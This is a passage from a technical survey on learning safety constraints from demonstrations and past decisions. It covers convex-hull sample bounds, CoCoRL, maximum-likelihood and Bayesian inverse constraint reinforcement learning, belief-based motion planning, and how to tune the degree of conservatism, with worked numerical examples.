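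For the 2023 bound, the observer adds the number of excluded decisions to the number that determine the fitted set, so eight support decisions and three excluded ones count as 11. The rule for excluding decisions must also meet the compression condition. Excluding the decision furthest from the average generally does not meet it, because every decision affects the average, and removing an ordinary one could change which decision is excluded.

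### How fast the hull grows

If decisions are spread evenly over the feasible set, the miss rate is the share of the set that the hull leaves out. We can then use the leave-one-out identity to derive rates of convergence from results about corners.

If the feasible set has a smooth, curved boundary, such as a ball, the number of corners grows as N^((d−1)/(d+1)) in d dimensions, so the miss rate falls as N^(−2/(d+1)). If the set is a polytope, meaning that a finite number of flat facets bound it, the number of corners grows only as (ln N)^(d−1), and the miss rate falls as (ln N)^(d−1)/N. In two dimensions, the long-run formulas give roughly these values:

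| Evenly spread decisions | Miss rate, true set of the running example | Miss rate, disc |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.24% | 0.73% |

The rates are much worse in higher dimensions. For a ball, the number of decisions needed to halve the miss rate rises as follows:

| Dimensions | Miss rate falls as | Increase in data that halves it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | N^(−2/3) | 2.8 times |
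| 4 | N^(−2/5) | 5.7 times |
| 10 | N^(−2/11) | 45 times |
| 14 | N^(−2/15) | 181 times |

In 14 dimensions, the polytope formula scales as (ln N)^13/N. The power of the logarithm grows faster than the denominator until N passes about 440,000, so the formula is no guide to smaller samples. A box in 14 dimensions has 28 limits, and the simpler scenario formula requires 1,240 decisions for a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence. The box needs far less data because the observer has assumed much more about the set's shape.

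An average miss rate also doesn't show where the gaps are. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) bounds the number of random points needed for the hull to have an even chance of covering a particular point. This number is always between 1/(2α) and (3d + 1)/α, where α is the point's Tukey depth, the smallest probability of any half-space containing it.

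The point (2.1,1.1) is feasible in the running example but not yet certified. A line through it can cut off a triangle with an area of 0.02 at the corner (2.2,1), so the point's depth is about 0.012. An observer would need between 42 and 588 evenly spread decisions for a 50% chance of certifying it. The corner has a depth of zero, so evenly spread decisions would never certify it.

### Optimal decisions recur at corners

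People who optimise spread their decisions unevenly over the feasible set. When the objective is linear and the feasible set is a polytope, at least one of its finitely many corners is always optimal. Once the observed decisions include every corner, their convex hull equals the feasible set.

Suppose the decision-maker in the running example maximises a linear objective whose direction is equally likely to be any angle. The probability of choosing a corner depends on how sharp it is:

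| Corner | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| (1,3) | 37.5% |
| (1,1) | 25% |
| (2.2,1) | 25% |
| (2.2,1.8) | 12.5% |

After 23 decisions, there is a 95% chance that all four corners of the true set have appeared. Once they have, the hull covers the whole set, whereas 1,000 evenly spread decisions would still miss about 1.8% of it.

However, the observer cannot tell from 23 decisions that the hull is complete. With four corners, the 2023 upper bound on the miss rate is 44% at 95% confidence. The leave-one-out estimate is more informative. It counts only corners recorded exactly once as misses, because a held-out decision at a repeated corner still lies in the hull of the rest. If each of the four corners has appeared at least twice, the estimated miss rate is zero, but this estimate has no confidence level.

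This advantage depends on the feasible set having corners. On a disc, every linear objective has its own optimum, so the same decision almost never recurs.

### CoCoRL's sample sizes

CoCoRL builds a hull from demonstrators' feature expectations. Lindner and colleagues measure its success by regret, the difference in reward between the best safe policy and the best policy in the hull. Regret suits an observer who wants to make good decisions, because parts of the safe set that no one would choose do not affect it. Unlike the safety guarantee, their regret theorems assume that each demonstrator's reward and the new reward come from the same distribution.

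The theorem for exactly optimal demonstrators also assumes that rewards are linear in the features. If the true safe set has n corners, the probability of any regret is at most δ once the number of demonstrators, k, reaches

k ≥ ln(δ/n) / ln(1 − δ/n)

For 20 corners and δ = 0.1, this is about 1,057 demonstrations.

The proof uses the fact that regret arises only when the new reward selects a corner that no demonstrator has shown. For a corner that a random reward selects with probability p, this happens with probability p(1 − p)^k after k demonstrations. This is small for common corners because they have probably been shown already, and for rare corners because the new reward probably won't select them. The theorem makes each of the n terms at most δ/n, but its bound is loose because it drops the factor p. The product p(1 − p)^k is largest at p = 1/(k + 1), and using this maximum shows that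 74 demonstrations are already enough for 20 corners.

In practice, the observer does not know n. The number of corners can grow roughly as the number of constraints to the power ⌊d/2⌋, so an upper bound on n may be enormous. If the observer also has to estimate feature expectations from a limited number of runs, another theorem applies, which allows a small regret. The figure then rises from 1,057 to about 2,394, and each demonstrator must provide many runs.

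The second main theorem covers demonstrators who are only approximately optimal. They choose among safe policies at random, with a probability proportional to exp(bG), where G is the policy's expected reward and b measures how strongly they favour better policies. This is called Boltzmann rationality. The stated requirement is

k ≥ ln(δ/n) / ln(1 − exp(−bd/(1 − γ)))

where d is the number of features and γ is the discount factor. With 20 corners, δ = 0.1, b = 1, d = 4 and γ = 0.9, this is more than 10^18 demonstrations.

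The formula also implausibly requires more demonstrations as the demonstrators become more rational, and none when b = 0 and they choose completely at random. This happens because the proof uses a lower bound on a probability density as if it were the probability of demonstrating a particular corner. When policies vary continuously, the probability of landing exactly on a corner is zero. Demonstrations can still come closer and closer to each corner, so regret can shrink towards zero, but the formula does not give the number of demonstrations this takes. The version for exact optimality does not have this problem.

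### When the guarantees fail

All these sample sizes assume that decisions are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. If either assumption fails, the guarantee about new decisions may not hold.

Dependence between decisions reduces the information in a sample. The 105 plans in the radiotherapy study came from only five originals, so using N = 105 in any of these formulas would be wrong. Successive states on one robot trajectory are also dependent, as are plans that one planner adapts from a template. It is safer to count each patient or whole run as one case, and to treat the case as missed if any of its records falls outside the estimate.

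When objectives change, decisions move to parts of the feasible set that earlier decision-makers had no reason to choose. Suppose past objectives in the running example led only to (1,1), (2.2,1) and (2.2,1.8), each of them many times. The hull is a triangle with an area of 0.48, and its miss rate under those objectives is zero. If the decision-maker then starts maximising x2, every new decision is (1,3) and the miss rate rises to 100%. In general, the miss rate of a fixed estimate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of decisions, which the old data alone do not determine.

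Using the estimate can change the distribution. If a hospital screens draft plans with a fitted set, planners may learn to submit drafts that only just pass. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, study problems in which the deployed solution affects the data. The binomial bound then holds only for the distribution that produced the sample, not the one that results from deploying the new solution. They propose repeatedly deploying a solution, collecting fresh data under it and refitting. They prove that this converges if the solution influences the data weakly enough and the samples grow over time.

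Collecting data until the hull stops growing also breaks the guarantee, because the formulas hold only if N is fixed in advance. An observer who wants to check the estimate up to ten times can divide β by ten and apply the bound at each check. This requires about 92 more decisions under the simpler formula with ε = 5%.

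## Using likelihoods and posteriors instead of worst-case bounds

The guarantees in the previous section hold for any distribution of decisions, but they bound only how often a new decision falls outside the estimate. An observer who knows how people choose among their feasible options can say more about the feasible set itself, using evidence that the worst-case sets do not use. For example, if people would often choose an option when it is available, but nobody in a long record has chosen it, the option is probably unavailable.

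### A limit on one variable

Suppose feasible decisions are numbers between 0 and an unknown limit θ. An observer has seen n independent decisions, and the largest is M. Feasibility alone implies only that θ is at least M. However large n is, θ could still be 2M or 1,000M.

Now suppose the observer also knows that every value between 0 and θ is equally likely. Each decision then has a probability density of 1/θ, and the likelihood, which measures how well each value of θ explains the data, is

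L(θ) = 1/θⁿ if θ ≥ M, and 0 otherwise

High limits fit the data poorly. If θ were 2M, all ten decisions would fall in the lower half of the range in only about one in 1,000 samples. The likelihood is highest at θ = M, so M is the maximum likelihood estimate. This estimate is almost always too low. With ten decisions, it falls short of θ by 9% on average.

To say how far above M the limit might be, the observer needs a prior, a distribution that describes what they believed before seeing the data. A common choice is a prior proportional to 1/θ, which gives the same weight to every doubling of θ. Multiplying it by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data:

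P(θ > t) = (M/t)ⁿ for every t ≥ M

Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit of 20^(1/n) × M.

| Decisions | 95% upper limit on θ | Highest value at least 95% likely to be feasible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20M | 1.053M |
| 5 | 1.82M | 1.010M |
| 10 | 1.35M | 1.005M |
| 100 | 1.03M | 1.0005M |

An observer who distrusts priors can still use the upper limit, because if values are equally likely, 20^(1/n) × M exceeds θ in exactly 95% of samples, whatever θ is.

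The limit fails if the decisions follow some other pattern. Suppose θ is 2 but the decision-maker never goes above 1, out of habit. After 100 decisions, M is about 1 and the upper limit is about 1.03, so the observer wrongly excludes nearly half of the feasible range. More data would move the limit even closer to 1. θ is still at least M, because every observed decision is feasible.

The same reasoning works in the plane. If every point of a feasible set S is equally likely to be chosen, the likelihood of five decisions is 1/(area of S)⁵. In the running example, the unit square has a likelihood of 1, and the true set, with an area of 1.68, has a likelihood of about 1/13. Every convex set that contains the decisions also contains their hull, so maximum likelihood under this model of choice returns the hull, which is the inner set.

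### Posterior inner and outer sets

Let p(x) be the posterior probability that x is feasible. For a chosen α below one half, the counterparts of the two worst-case sets are

posterior inner set = all x with p(x) ≥ 1 − α

posterior outer set = all x with p(x) ≥ α

With ten decisions and α = 5%, the posterior inner set in the example above runs from 0 to 1.005M, and the posterior outer set runs from 0 to 1.35M. If the posterior gives zero probability to every set that the worst-case method excludes, the worst-case inner set lies inside the posterior inner set, and the posterior outer set lies inside the worst-case outer set. A model that allows for occasional violations may not meet this condition, because it can give some probability to sets that leave out an accepted decision. A point in the worst-case inner set may then have a low posterior probability of being feasible.

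Both definitions concern one point at a time. Suppose the observer knows that exactly one of 100 cells is unsafe and considers each equally likely to be the unsafe one. Every cell is safe with probability 99%, so all 100 belong to the posterior inner set at α = 5%. But a path through 20 of them is safe with probability only 80%, and the inner set certainly contains the unsafe cell.

Multiplying the probabilities along a path is also wrong, because the cells are not independent. On the five-by-five grid described earlier, the data left three possible unsafe sets, which differ in two cells. One set contains the first cell, another contains the second, and the third contains both. If the three sets are equally likely, each cell is safe with probability 1/3. Multiplying would give a path through both cells a 1/9 chance of being safe, but the actual chance is zero because every set contains at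 least one of the two cells.

To find how likely a whole region or trajectory is to be safe, the observer has to add up the probabilities of all the constraint sets that allow every part of it. But the interval in the first example needs only the probability that its highest point is feasible, because everything below that point is then feasible too.

### Maximum likelihood for trajectories

People do not choose routes with equal probability, because they prefer good ones. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe their choices with the maximum-entropy model. A demonstrator follows a trajectory ξ with probability

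P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ))/Z if ξ satisfies the constraints, and 0 otherwise

Here R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward, and β measures how strongly the demonstrator prefers better trajectories, like b in the earlier Boltzmann model. Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all feasible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. As *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, this distribution is the most random one that matches the average features of the demonstrations.

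Suppose a robot can reach its goal by three routes, its reward is minus the length of the route, and β is 1.

| Route | Length | Probability, nothing forbidden | Probability, A forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 66.5% | 0% |
| B | 3 | 24.5% | 73.1% |
| C | 4 | 9.0% | 26.9% |

The demonstrator takes route B ten times. Forbidding route A makes each demonstration about three times as likely, and all ten together about 57,000 times as likely. In general, if a constraint forbids trajectories with a combined probability of q and no demonstration breaks it, the likelihood of N demonstrations rises by a factor of 1/(1 − q)^N. The maximum-likelihood constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstration.

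The observer has to restrict the choice of constraints. If any combination were allowed, the likelihood would be highest when the observer forbade every state and action that does not appear in a demonstration. Scobee and Sastry build the list one constraint at a time:

1. Start with a model of the environment and a known reward, but without the unknown constraints.
2. Calculate the share of trajectories that would use each state, each action and each feature at least once.
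3. Among those that no demonstration uses, forbid the one with the largest share.
4. Recalculate the shares under the new constraint and repeat.
5. Stop when the next constraint would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold.

An existing algorithm for the second step counts every time a trajectory uses a feature, so it can count one trajectory many times. Scobee and Sastry modified the algorithm to count each trajectory once.

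Greedily choosing the best single constraint at each step may not give the best list, but Scobee and Sastry prove that two such steps remove at least 75% as much probability as the best pair. The guaranteed share falls towards 63% as the list grows.

The method measures fit with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model predicts each trajectory as often as it appears in the data. Forbidding trajectories that have total probability q under the current model lowers the divergence by −ln(1 − q). The method adds a constraint only if this decrease exceeds 0.1, which means the constraint must remove more than 9.5% of the trajectories that the current model predicts.

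This rule does not depend on the number of demonstrations. In the route example, the method forbids A and then C, because C makes up 26.9% of the predictions once A is forbidden. It would do the same after a single demonstration of B, when the absence of C is very weak evidence that C is forbidden. The worst-case method, assuming B was optimal, would rule out A and leave C undecided.

The result also depends on β. If β were 3, the method would stop after forbidding A, because C would then make up only 4.7% of the predictions. A careful optimiser would rarely take the longest route even if it were open.

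Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The agent had to cross from one corner to another by a short path, and the hidden constraints forbade certain states, actions and features. The method found constraints of all three kinds, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The agent would rarely have made that move even if allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban. False constraints were more common with fewer demonstrations and lower thresholds. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the fit looked excellent even though many of the inferred constraints were false.

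In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers first learned a reward from people crossing the empty room, then inferred constraints on a grid of one-foot squares. The method detected the obstacle in the middle of the room. It marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered, but those made the others unlikely to be visited. It also wrongly marked three free squares. Lowering the threshold might have marked the rest of the obstacle, but also more free squares.

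The method needs demonstrations without violations, because it can never forbid a state that a demonstration has crossed even once. It is also exact only if actions have predictable results. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version for random environments, which models each choice using only what the agent knows at that step. This version forbids an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state exceeds a limit.

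When states are continuous, the observer cannot list the candidates. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood and trains a neural network to give each state and action a feasibility between 0 and 1. The method also penalises large forbidden regions, because otherwise the network could again forbid everything outside the demonstrations.

### A posterior over constraint sets

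Maximum likelihood returns one set of constraints and does not show how much better that set is than the alternatives. In the route example, suppose the observer initially thinks A is as likely to be closed as open, and knows that B and C are open. After one demonstration of B, the posterior probability that A is closed is 75%. After ten, the odds are about 57,000 to 1 that A is closed.

*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) estimates such probabilities for whole sets of forbidden states, using a method called Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL). A nine-by-nine grid has 2^81, or about 2.4 × 10^24, possible sets, so the observer has to sample them. For each candidate set, BICRL computes how a nearly optimal agent would behave and how likely that agent would be to produce the demonstrations. It uses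 these likelihoods to sample candidates in proportion to their posterior probability. The share of samples that forbid a state estimates the probability that the state is unsafe, which is the probability needed to construct the posterior inner and outer sets.

Because the likelihood is a product over steps, the observer can use parts of trajectories or even unconnected state-action pairs. BICRL estimates a penalty for violations along with the set. Because this penalty is finite, one violation does not rule out a constraint. Suppose the demonstrator takes B ten times and A once. If A can only be open or completely closed, the one visit shows that it is open. If the alternative to being open is a penalty of 5 for entering A, the odds are still about 1,000 to 1 that the penalty exists.

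A penalty, unlike a prohibition, can fail to prevent a choice when the task changes. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the shortest path earns 10 and the second shortest earns 9, but the expert takes the second. A penalty of 1.5 on the shortest path would explain this. In a new task where the second path earns only 8, an agent with this penalty would score 8.5 on the shortest path and take it, although a prohibition would still rule it out.

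Two details in the survey's description of BICRL could mislead someone who implements it. First, its formula multiplies the penalty by the logarithm of a label that is 0 for a forbidden action. That logarithm is minus infinity, so the formula rules out the action regardless of the penalty's size. Second, each run uses the previous run's posterior as its prior, which is correct only if each run has new demonstrations. In the one-variable example, counting the same ten decisions twice would lower the upper limit from 1.35M to 1.16M.

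Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods and that the resulting policies were safer. To reduce the computation, they also propose a hierarchical version that infers constraints in parts of the space and then combines them. The computationally demanding step is working out a new policy for every candidate set. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, avoid this step by asking people to rank groups of demonstrations. The observer then looks for constraints that explain the ranking, which can also show that some violations are worse than others.

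For continuous states, *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) approximates the posterior with a neural network. For each state and action, the network returns the two parameters of a beta distribution over feasibility. The parameters (9,1) and (90,10) both give an average feasibility of 0.9, but the first distribution is about three times as wide, which indicates that the estimate rests on less evidence. Researchers usually reduce the posterior to its average constraint, but Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this average may be looser than the true constraint.

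### Planning with a belief

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, combine a posterior with the earlier KKT method, in which a list of parameters θ describes the unsafe region. They assume that a demonstration is equally likely under every θ for which it is locally optimal, and impossible under every other. The posterior, which they call a belief, is then easy to describe:

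belief = the prior, set to zero for every inconsistent θ and rescaled to add up to 1

This belief does not take absent decisions into account. The data rule out some constraints, but the relative probabilities of those that remain come only from the prior. In the one-variable example, suppose the prior is uniform between 0 and 10, and M is 1. If every θ above M gets the same likelihood, the 95% upper limit is 9.55 whether there are ten decisions or 1,000.

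The observer finds the consistent values by solving a mixed-integer program for the largest box of parameters in which every θ satisfies the KKT conditions. The observer then excludes that box and searches again until no consistent values remain. The search always ends if the unsafe region is a union of boxes.

The planner requires a whole trajectory to be safe with a chosen probability:

total belief in the values of θ that make the whole trajectory safe ≥ 1 − ε

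Suppose the observer knows the sides and top of the pillar from the earlier example, but thinks its lower edge is equally likely to be anywhere from x2 = 1.0 to 1.3. The position (1.7,1.05) is safe with probability 83%, and (1.7,1.15) with probability 50%. A path through both is safe with probability 50%, because if the higher position is outside the pillar, the lower one is too. Multiplying the two probabilities would incorrectly give 42%.

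Computing the exact probability that a trajectory is safe is usually too hard, so the planner adds up the belief only over values of θ in a limited number of boxes. The result can underestimate the true probability but never overestimate it. The planner can also look for the trajectory most likely to be safe, or minimise the cost divided by the probability of safety. As the robot moves and its sensors detect free or blocked space, it updates the belief and plans again.

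Chou and colleagues tested this in three simulations. In the first, a quadcopter carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size, after one demonstration. It had too little time to take a route that was safe under every possible constraint, so a planner that required guaranteed safety would have found no route. The belief-based planner averaged 0.54 violations. A planner that sampled possible constraints and satisfied as many as it could averaged 1.30, and one that avoided only regions known to be unsafe averaged 9.10.

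In the second, a quadcopter flew through a maze after five demonstrations that left 30 parameters uncertain. Its sensors had a range of two metres, and the planner never let it enter a state from which a collision would be unavoidable. The planner's average cost was 1.28, compared with 6.29 for one that used only the guaranteed safe set and 5.51 for one that explored optimistically.

The researchers drew the true constraints in both experiments evenly from the belief, so the results show how well the planner works when the prior is right. The planner could do much worse with a poor prior, and a prior that looks neutral may not be. For example, if a circular obstacle has a radius between 1 and 2, the probability that the radius exceeds 1.5 is 50% under a prior that is uniform in the radius, but 58% under one that is uniform in the area.

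In the third experiment, a robot arm moving past a shelf hit a box that its model did not include. No single box could explain the demonstrations, the free space and the collision together, so the method added a second one and planned again. The arm reached its goal at a cost of 8.19, compared with 18.24 without the demonstrations and the box model, and 143.31 for an optimistic planner. The method recovered because the collision ruled out every constraint in the belief. It would not have detected the error if the wrong model had still fitted the data.

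### Learning a safe policy directly

The neural-network methods above usually judge a trajectory by multiplying the feasibilities of its steps. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* argues that this can be both too strict and too lax. One step with a feasibility of 0.01 limits the whole trajectory's feasibility to at most 0.01, even if the agent returns to safety immediately. But the likelihood also grows exponentially with reward, so a step with a feasibility of 0.5 looks worthwhile to the agent if it adds more than ln 2 (about 0.69) to the total reward.

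The paper's alternative, SafeQIL, evaluates individual actions. Each action gets a Q-value, the total discounted reward that the agent can expect after taking it. The reward at each step is

s × (task reward) + (1 − s) × (safety penalty)

where s is the estimated probability that the current state belongs to the demonstrated ones. An agent that has strayed collects penalties until it returns, so actions that lead back to familiar states have higher values. Training also reduces the value of an action in an unfamiliar state if it exceeds that of the nearest demonstrated state and action. This keeps a large reward in unknown territory from attracting the agent.

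SafeQIL treats unfamiliar states as doubtful regardless of why demonstrators stayed away from them. In the route example, it would penalise A and C alike, although C's length is enough to explain why few people would take it. It also produces a policy but no constraint set, so a hospital cannot use it to check whether a particular plan is acceptable. It learns partly by letting the agent act, which requires a simulator or a place where mistakes are harmless.

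Methods that do learn a constraint this way must choose the constraint, its weight and the agent's policy together. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this as an inherently complex three-level optimisation and asks whether ordinary reward learning could replace it. Liu and colleagues report that a similar simplification made training more stable but the learned constraints harder to transfer to new tasks. CoCoRL's counterexamples suggest the same risk of poor transfer.

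### Choosing between the approaches

| Approach | Main assumptions | Output | With few data | If the model of choice is wrong | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sets | Hypothesis class, correct labels, and optimality for the cuts | Inner and outer sets | Small inner set, large outer set | Hull of feasible decisions stays correct, but cuts may exclude feasible points | One small program per question, harder for trajectories |
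| Maximum likelihood | Known reward and β, no violations | One list of constraints | Often forbids too much | Forbids options people merely avoid | One pass through the model per step of the list |
| BICRL | Known reward and β, a prior | Probability of each constraint set | Stays close to the prior | Becomes more confident in the wrong answer | A new policy for every candidate |
| KKT belief | Known cost and shape, local optimality, a prior | Probability that a whole plan is safe | Stays close to the prior | May give the true constraint zero probability | Mixed-integer programs, from seconds to minutes |
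| SafeQIL | Known reward, safe demonstrations | A policy | Penalises most of the space | Penalises safe states that nobody visited | Reinforcement learning with trial runs |

The best argument for worst-case bounds is that the convex hull does not depend on why people made their choices. Suppose that A is open in the route example, but the demonstrator takes B because it has a better view. After ten walks, the Bayesian observer would put the odds that A is closed at 57,000 to 1, and further walks would strengthen the error. The observer who certifies only what people have done would still correctly conclude that B is open. This advantage does not extend to the outer set, because an optimality cut would wrongly exclude A after one walk.

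Probabilities work better than worst-case bounds when people make occasional mistakes. If the demonstrator takes B once and then A, an observer who assumed that each choice was optimal has no feasible set left that fits both choices. The Bayesian observer, who had given a 75% probability to A being closed, learns that it is open.

Correct records can also outweigh a false one, which is impossible with the hull. In a version of the one-variable example, the true decisions reach up to 1, but one false record is 1.6. The observer assumes that 1% of records are wrong and that wrong ones are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. With 13 correct records, a limit of 1.6 explains the data better than a limit of 1, but with 14 or more, the limit of 1 is better, and the observer can treat the false record as an error without deleting it.

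Probabilities are also useful in practice. When many constraints are uncertain, the guaranteed safe set can be too small or fragmented to contain a useful plan, as the maze experiment illustrates. An observer who still has to act needs some way to rank the options that have not been shown to be safe or unsafe, and refusing to state a probability does not make the choice any safer.

Which argument is stronger depends on how well the observer can explain why some decisions are missing. An unused option is informative if tasks vary at random and the reward is well understood, but not if planners follow templates or habits. The records give some indication of which case applies. In the one-variable example, if 95 of 100 decisions lie below M/2, they are clearly not evenly spread, so the observer should not use the limit of 1.03M.

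An observer can also combine worst-case bounds with a posterior. If the labels are correct and the feasible set is convex, every point in the convex hull of the accepted decisions is feasible, even if a probability model gives it a low probability of being feasible. The observer can keep those points as certified and use the posterior only to rank points in the undecided region.

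## Setting the degree of conservatism

An observer who has built both sets still has to decide which points in the undecided region to allow. Allowing too few means losing value or finding no acceptable decision, while allowing too many means some decisions will violate the constraints.

Suppose the new objective in the running example is to maximise 2x1 + x2. The best point in the inner set is (2,2), with a value of 6, and the best point in the outer set is (3,1), with a value of 7. The true optimum is (2.2,1.8), with a value of 6.2. Optimising over the inner set therefore gives up 0.2, or about 3% of the optimal value, while optimising over the outer set selects (3,1), which is infeasible.

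Caution leads to a much larger loss if the new task adds a requirement. If an order needs x1 to be at least 2.1, no point in the inner set meets this requirement, and the observer loses the whole order even though the true set contains suitable decisions.

A list of limits can also be too strict even when each limit looks reasonable. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi compared their radiotherapy plans with eight clinical limits. Between 30% and 100% of the accepted plans met each limit, but none met all eight. The data probably exaggerate the problem, because the perturbed copies have doses changed by up to 20%. Such a change can easily push a plan outside limits that require nearly all of the target to receive about 39 to 46 gray.

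### Blending the inner and outer sets

A simple way to set the degree of caution is to mix the two sets with a weight a between 0 and 1:

blended set = all points (1 − a)h + ao, with h in the inner set and o in the outer set

Mathematicians call this a Minkowski combination. It equals the inner set when a = 0 and the outer set when a = 1. For a linear objective, the best point in the blend is the weighted average of the best points in the two sets. Here that point is (1 − a)(2,2) + a(3,1) = (2 + a, 2 − a), with an objective value of 6 + a.

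| Weight a | Chosen point | Value | Feasible? | Share of true set covered | Infeasible area included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2,2) | 6 | Yes | 60% | 0 |
| 0.1 | (2.1,1.9) | 6.1 | Yes | 71% | 0 |
| 0.2 | (2.2,1.8) | 6.2 | Yes | 81% | 0 |
| 0.5 | (2.5,1.5) | 6.5 | No | 93% | 0.195 |
| 1 | (3,1) | 7 | No | 100% | 0.32 |

The chosen point is feasible only if a is at most 0.2, because the true limit on x1 is 2.2. The observer cannot determine this limit from the data, which show only that it is between 2 and 3.

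The right weight also depends on the objective. If the observer wants to maximise x2, the best value in the blend is 2 + a, which is achievable for every a up to 1. A weight of 0.2 would lose 0.8 of the possible improvement, because the blend expands equally into both undecided triangles, although one is entirely feasible and the other is mostly infeasible.

Rejected examples make a given weight safer. If the decision-maker rejects (2.4,1.2), the highest value in the outer set falls from 7 to just under 20/3, and the chosen point stays feasible up to a = 0.3. The blend also never contains a rejected decision z. If z equaled (1 − a)h + ao, then o would be z + ((1 − a)/a)(z − h), which lies in the exclusion cone of z, so the observer has already removed it from the outer set.

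Blending fails if the outer set is unbounded in the direction of the objective, because any positive weight on that set then gives an unbounded value. This would happen in the radiotherapy study if someone wanted to raise a dose and had no rejected plans.

### Putting a price on each error

Before choosing a weight, the observer can express both errors in the same units. Suppose they propose (2 + a, 2 − a). If the decision-maker accepts it, the observer gains a compared with the safe choice, (2,2). If the decision-maker refuses, the observer falls back on (2,2) and pays a price C for the delay. Let L be the largest acceptable weight, which the observer does not know. The expected gain is

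a × P(L ≥ a) − C × P(L < a)

If every L between 0 and 1 seems equally likely, this becomes a(1 − a) − Ca, which is highest at a = (1 − C)/2 for C below 1. With no penalty for refusals (C = 0), the best weight is 0.5. At C = 0.6 it is 0.2, and at C = 1 or more the observer should stay in the inner set. The best weight depends on the belief about L as well as on C. An observer with C = 0.2 would choose a = 0.4, and the decision-maker would refuse.

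Sometimes the damage grows with the size of the violation, as with overtime or wear on a machine. Suppose each unit of unused value costs u and each unit beyond the limit costs v. Raising a slightly saves u if the limit is higher and costs v if it is lower, so the best weight satisfies

P(L < a) = u/(u + v)

If going over is four times as bad as falling short, the observer should accept a 20% chance of going over. With the same belief about L, this gives a = 0.2.

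### When a weight is not a price

In *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints*, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025) build the trade-off into the training of a model that predicts unknown numbers in the constraints, such as the metal content of a supplier's ore, from related measurements. They know the true numbers for the training cases, unlike an observer who has only past decisions.

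The method combines two losses. The first, weighted by the infeasibility-aversion coefficient α, penalises predictions that lead to an infeasible decision. The second, weighted by 1 − α, penalises predictions that rule out the true optimum.

They tested this on three problems. Two involved choosing the most valuable set of items from 50 without exceeding three capacities, with either the items' weights or the capacities unknown. In the third, a factory had to buy enough copper and zinc from ten suppliers at the lowest cost. Each cell in the table gives the share of infeasible decisions, followed by the average regret, which is how far the feasible decisions fell short of the best possible value.

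| Setting | Unknown weights | Unknown capacities | Copper and zinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | 95.2%, 1.7% | 79.1%, 12.3% | 79.0%, 8.1% |
| α = 0.4 | 57.0%, 3.9% | 15.3%, 33.0% | 57.1%, 19.5% |
| α = 0.5 | 13.4%, 8.1% | 5.3%, 39.2% | 47.1%, 27.0% |
| α = 0.8 | 6.5%, 12.7% | 3.8%, 42.8% | 17.4%, 48.6% |
| Ordinary training for accurate predictions | 33.5%, 6.3% | 58.8%, 17.1% | 53.2%, 16.9% |

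The coefficient α controls the trade-off, but its value alone doesn't determine how often decisions are infeasible. At α = 0.5, 5% of decisions were infeasible in one problem and 47% in another. One likely reason is that both losses depend on how far a decision is from each limit, measured in the problem's own units. At α = 1, the model could learn capacities so small that the best decision is to pack nothing, which is always feasible.

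Low regret can also be misleading. With unknown weights and α = 0.2, regret was only 1.7%, but this figure covers fewer than 5% of the decisions because the rest were infeasible. A user should therefore try several values of α on separate cases, record both errors and weigh them by how much each matters in their application. Someone whose data contain only accepted decisions cannot do this because they cannot count violations.

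### What each setting controls

The methods in earlier sections have their own settings for caution, and these control different things.

| Setting | What it controls | More cautious when | Can a user interpret it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend weight, a | How far the estimate extends from the inner set towards the outer set | Lower | As a share of the gap, but not as a risk |
| Safety margin | Distance from the edge of the estimate | Higher, if the margin shrinks the set | Yes, if errors have a known limit |
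| Hypothesis class | Which unseen points the observer certifies | Broader | Yes, as a factual claim about the constraints |
| Violation level in the scenario approach | How often a new decision falls outside the estimate | Does not control feasibility | Yes, but as a statement about prediction |
| Miss rate in conformal prediction | How often the method fails to flag the next unsafe state | Lower | Yes, while conditions stay the same |
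| Posterior threshold | How likely each point must be to be feasible | Higher | Yes, if the prior and the model of choice are right |
| Infeasibility-aversion coefficient | Balance between two training losses | Higher | Only after testing |

A posterior threshold is the easiest setting to relate to gains and losses. If a decision gains G when feasible and loses C when infeasible, it is worth taking when its probability of being feasible exceeds C/(C + G). A threshold of 95% is therefore right only if a violation is 19 times as bad as a missed opportunity.

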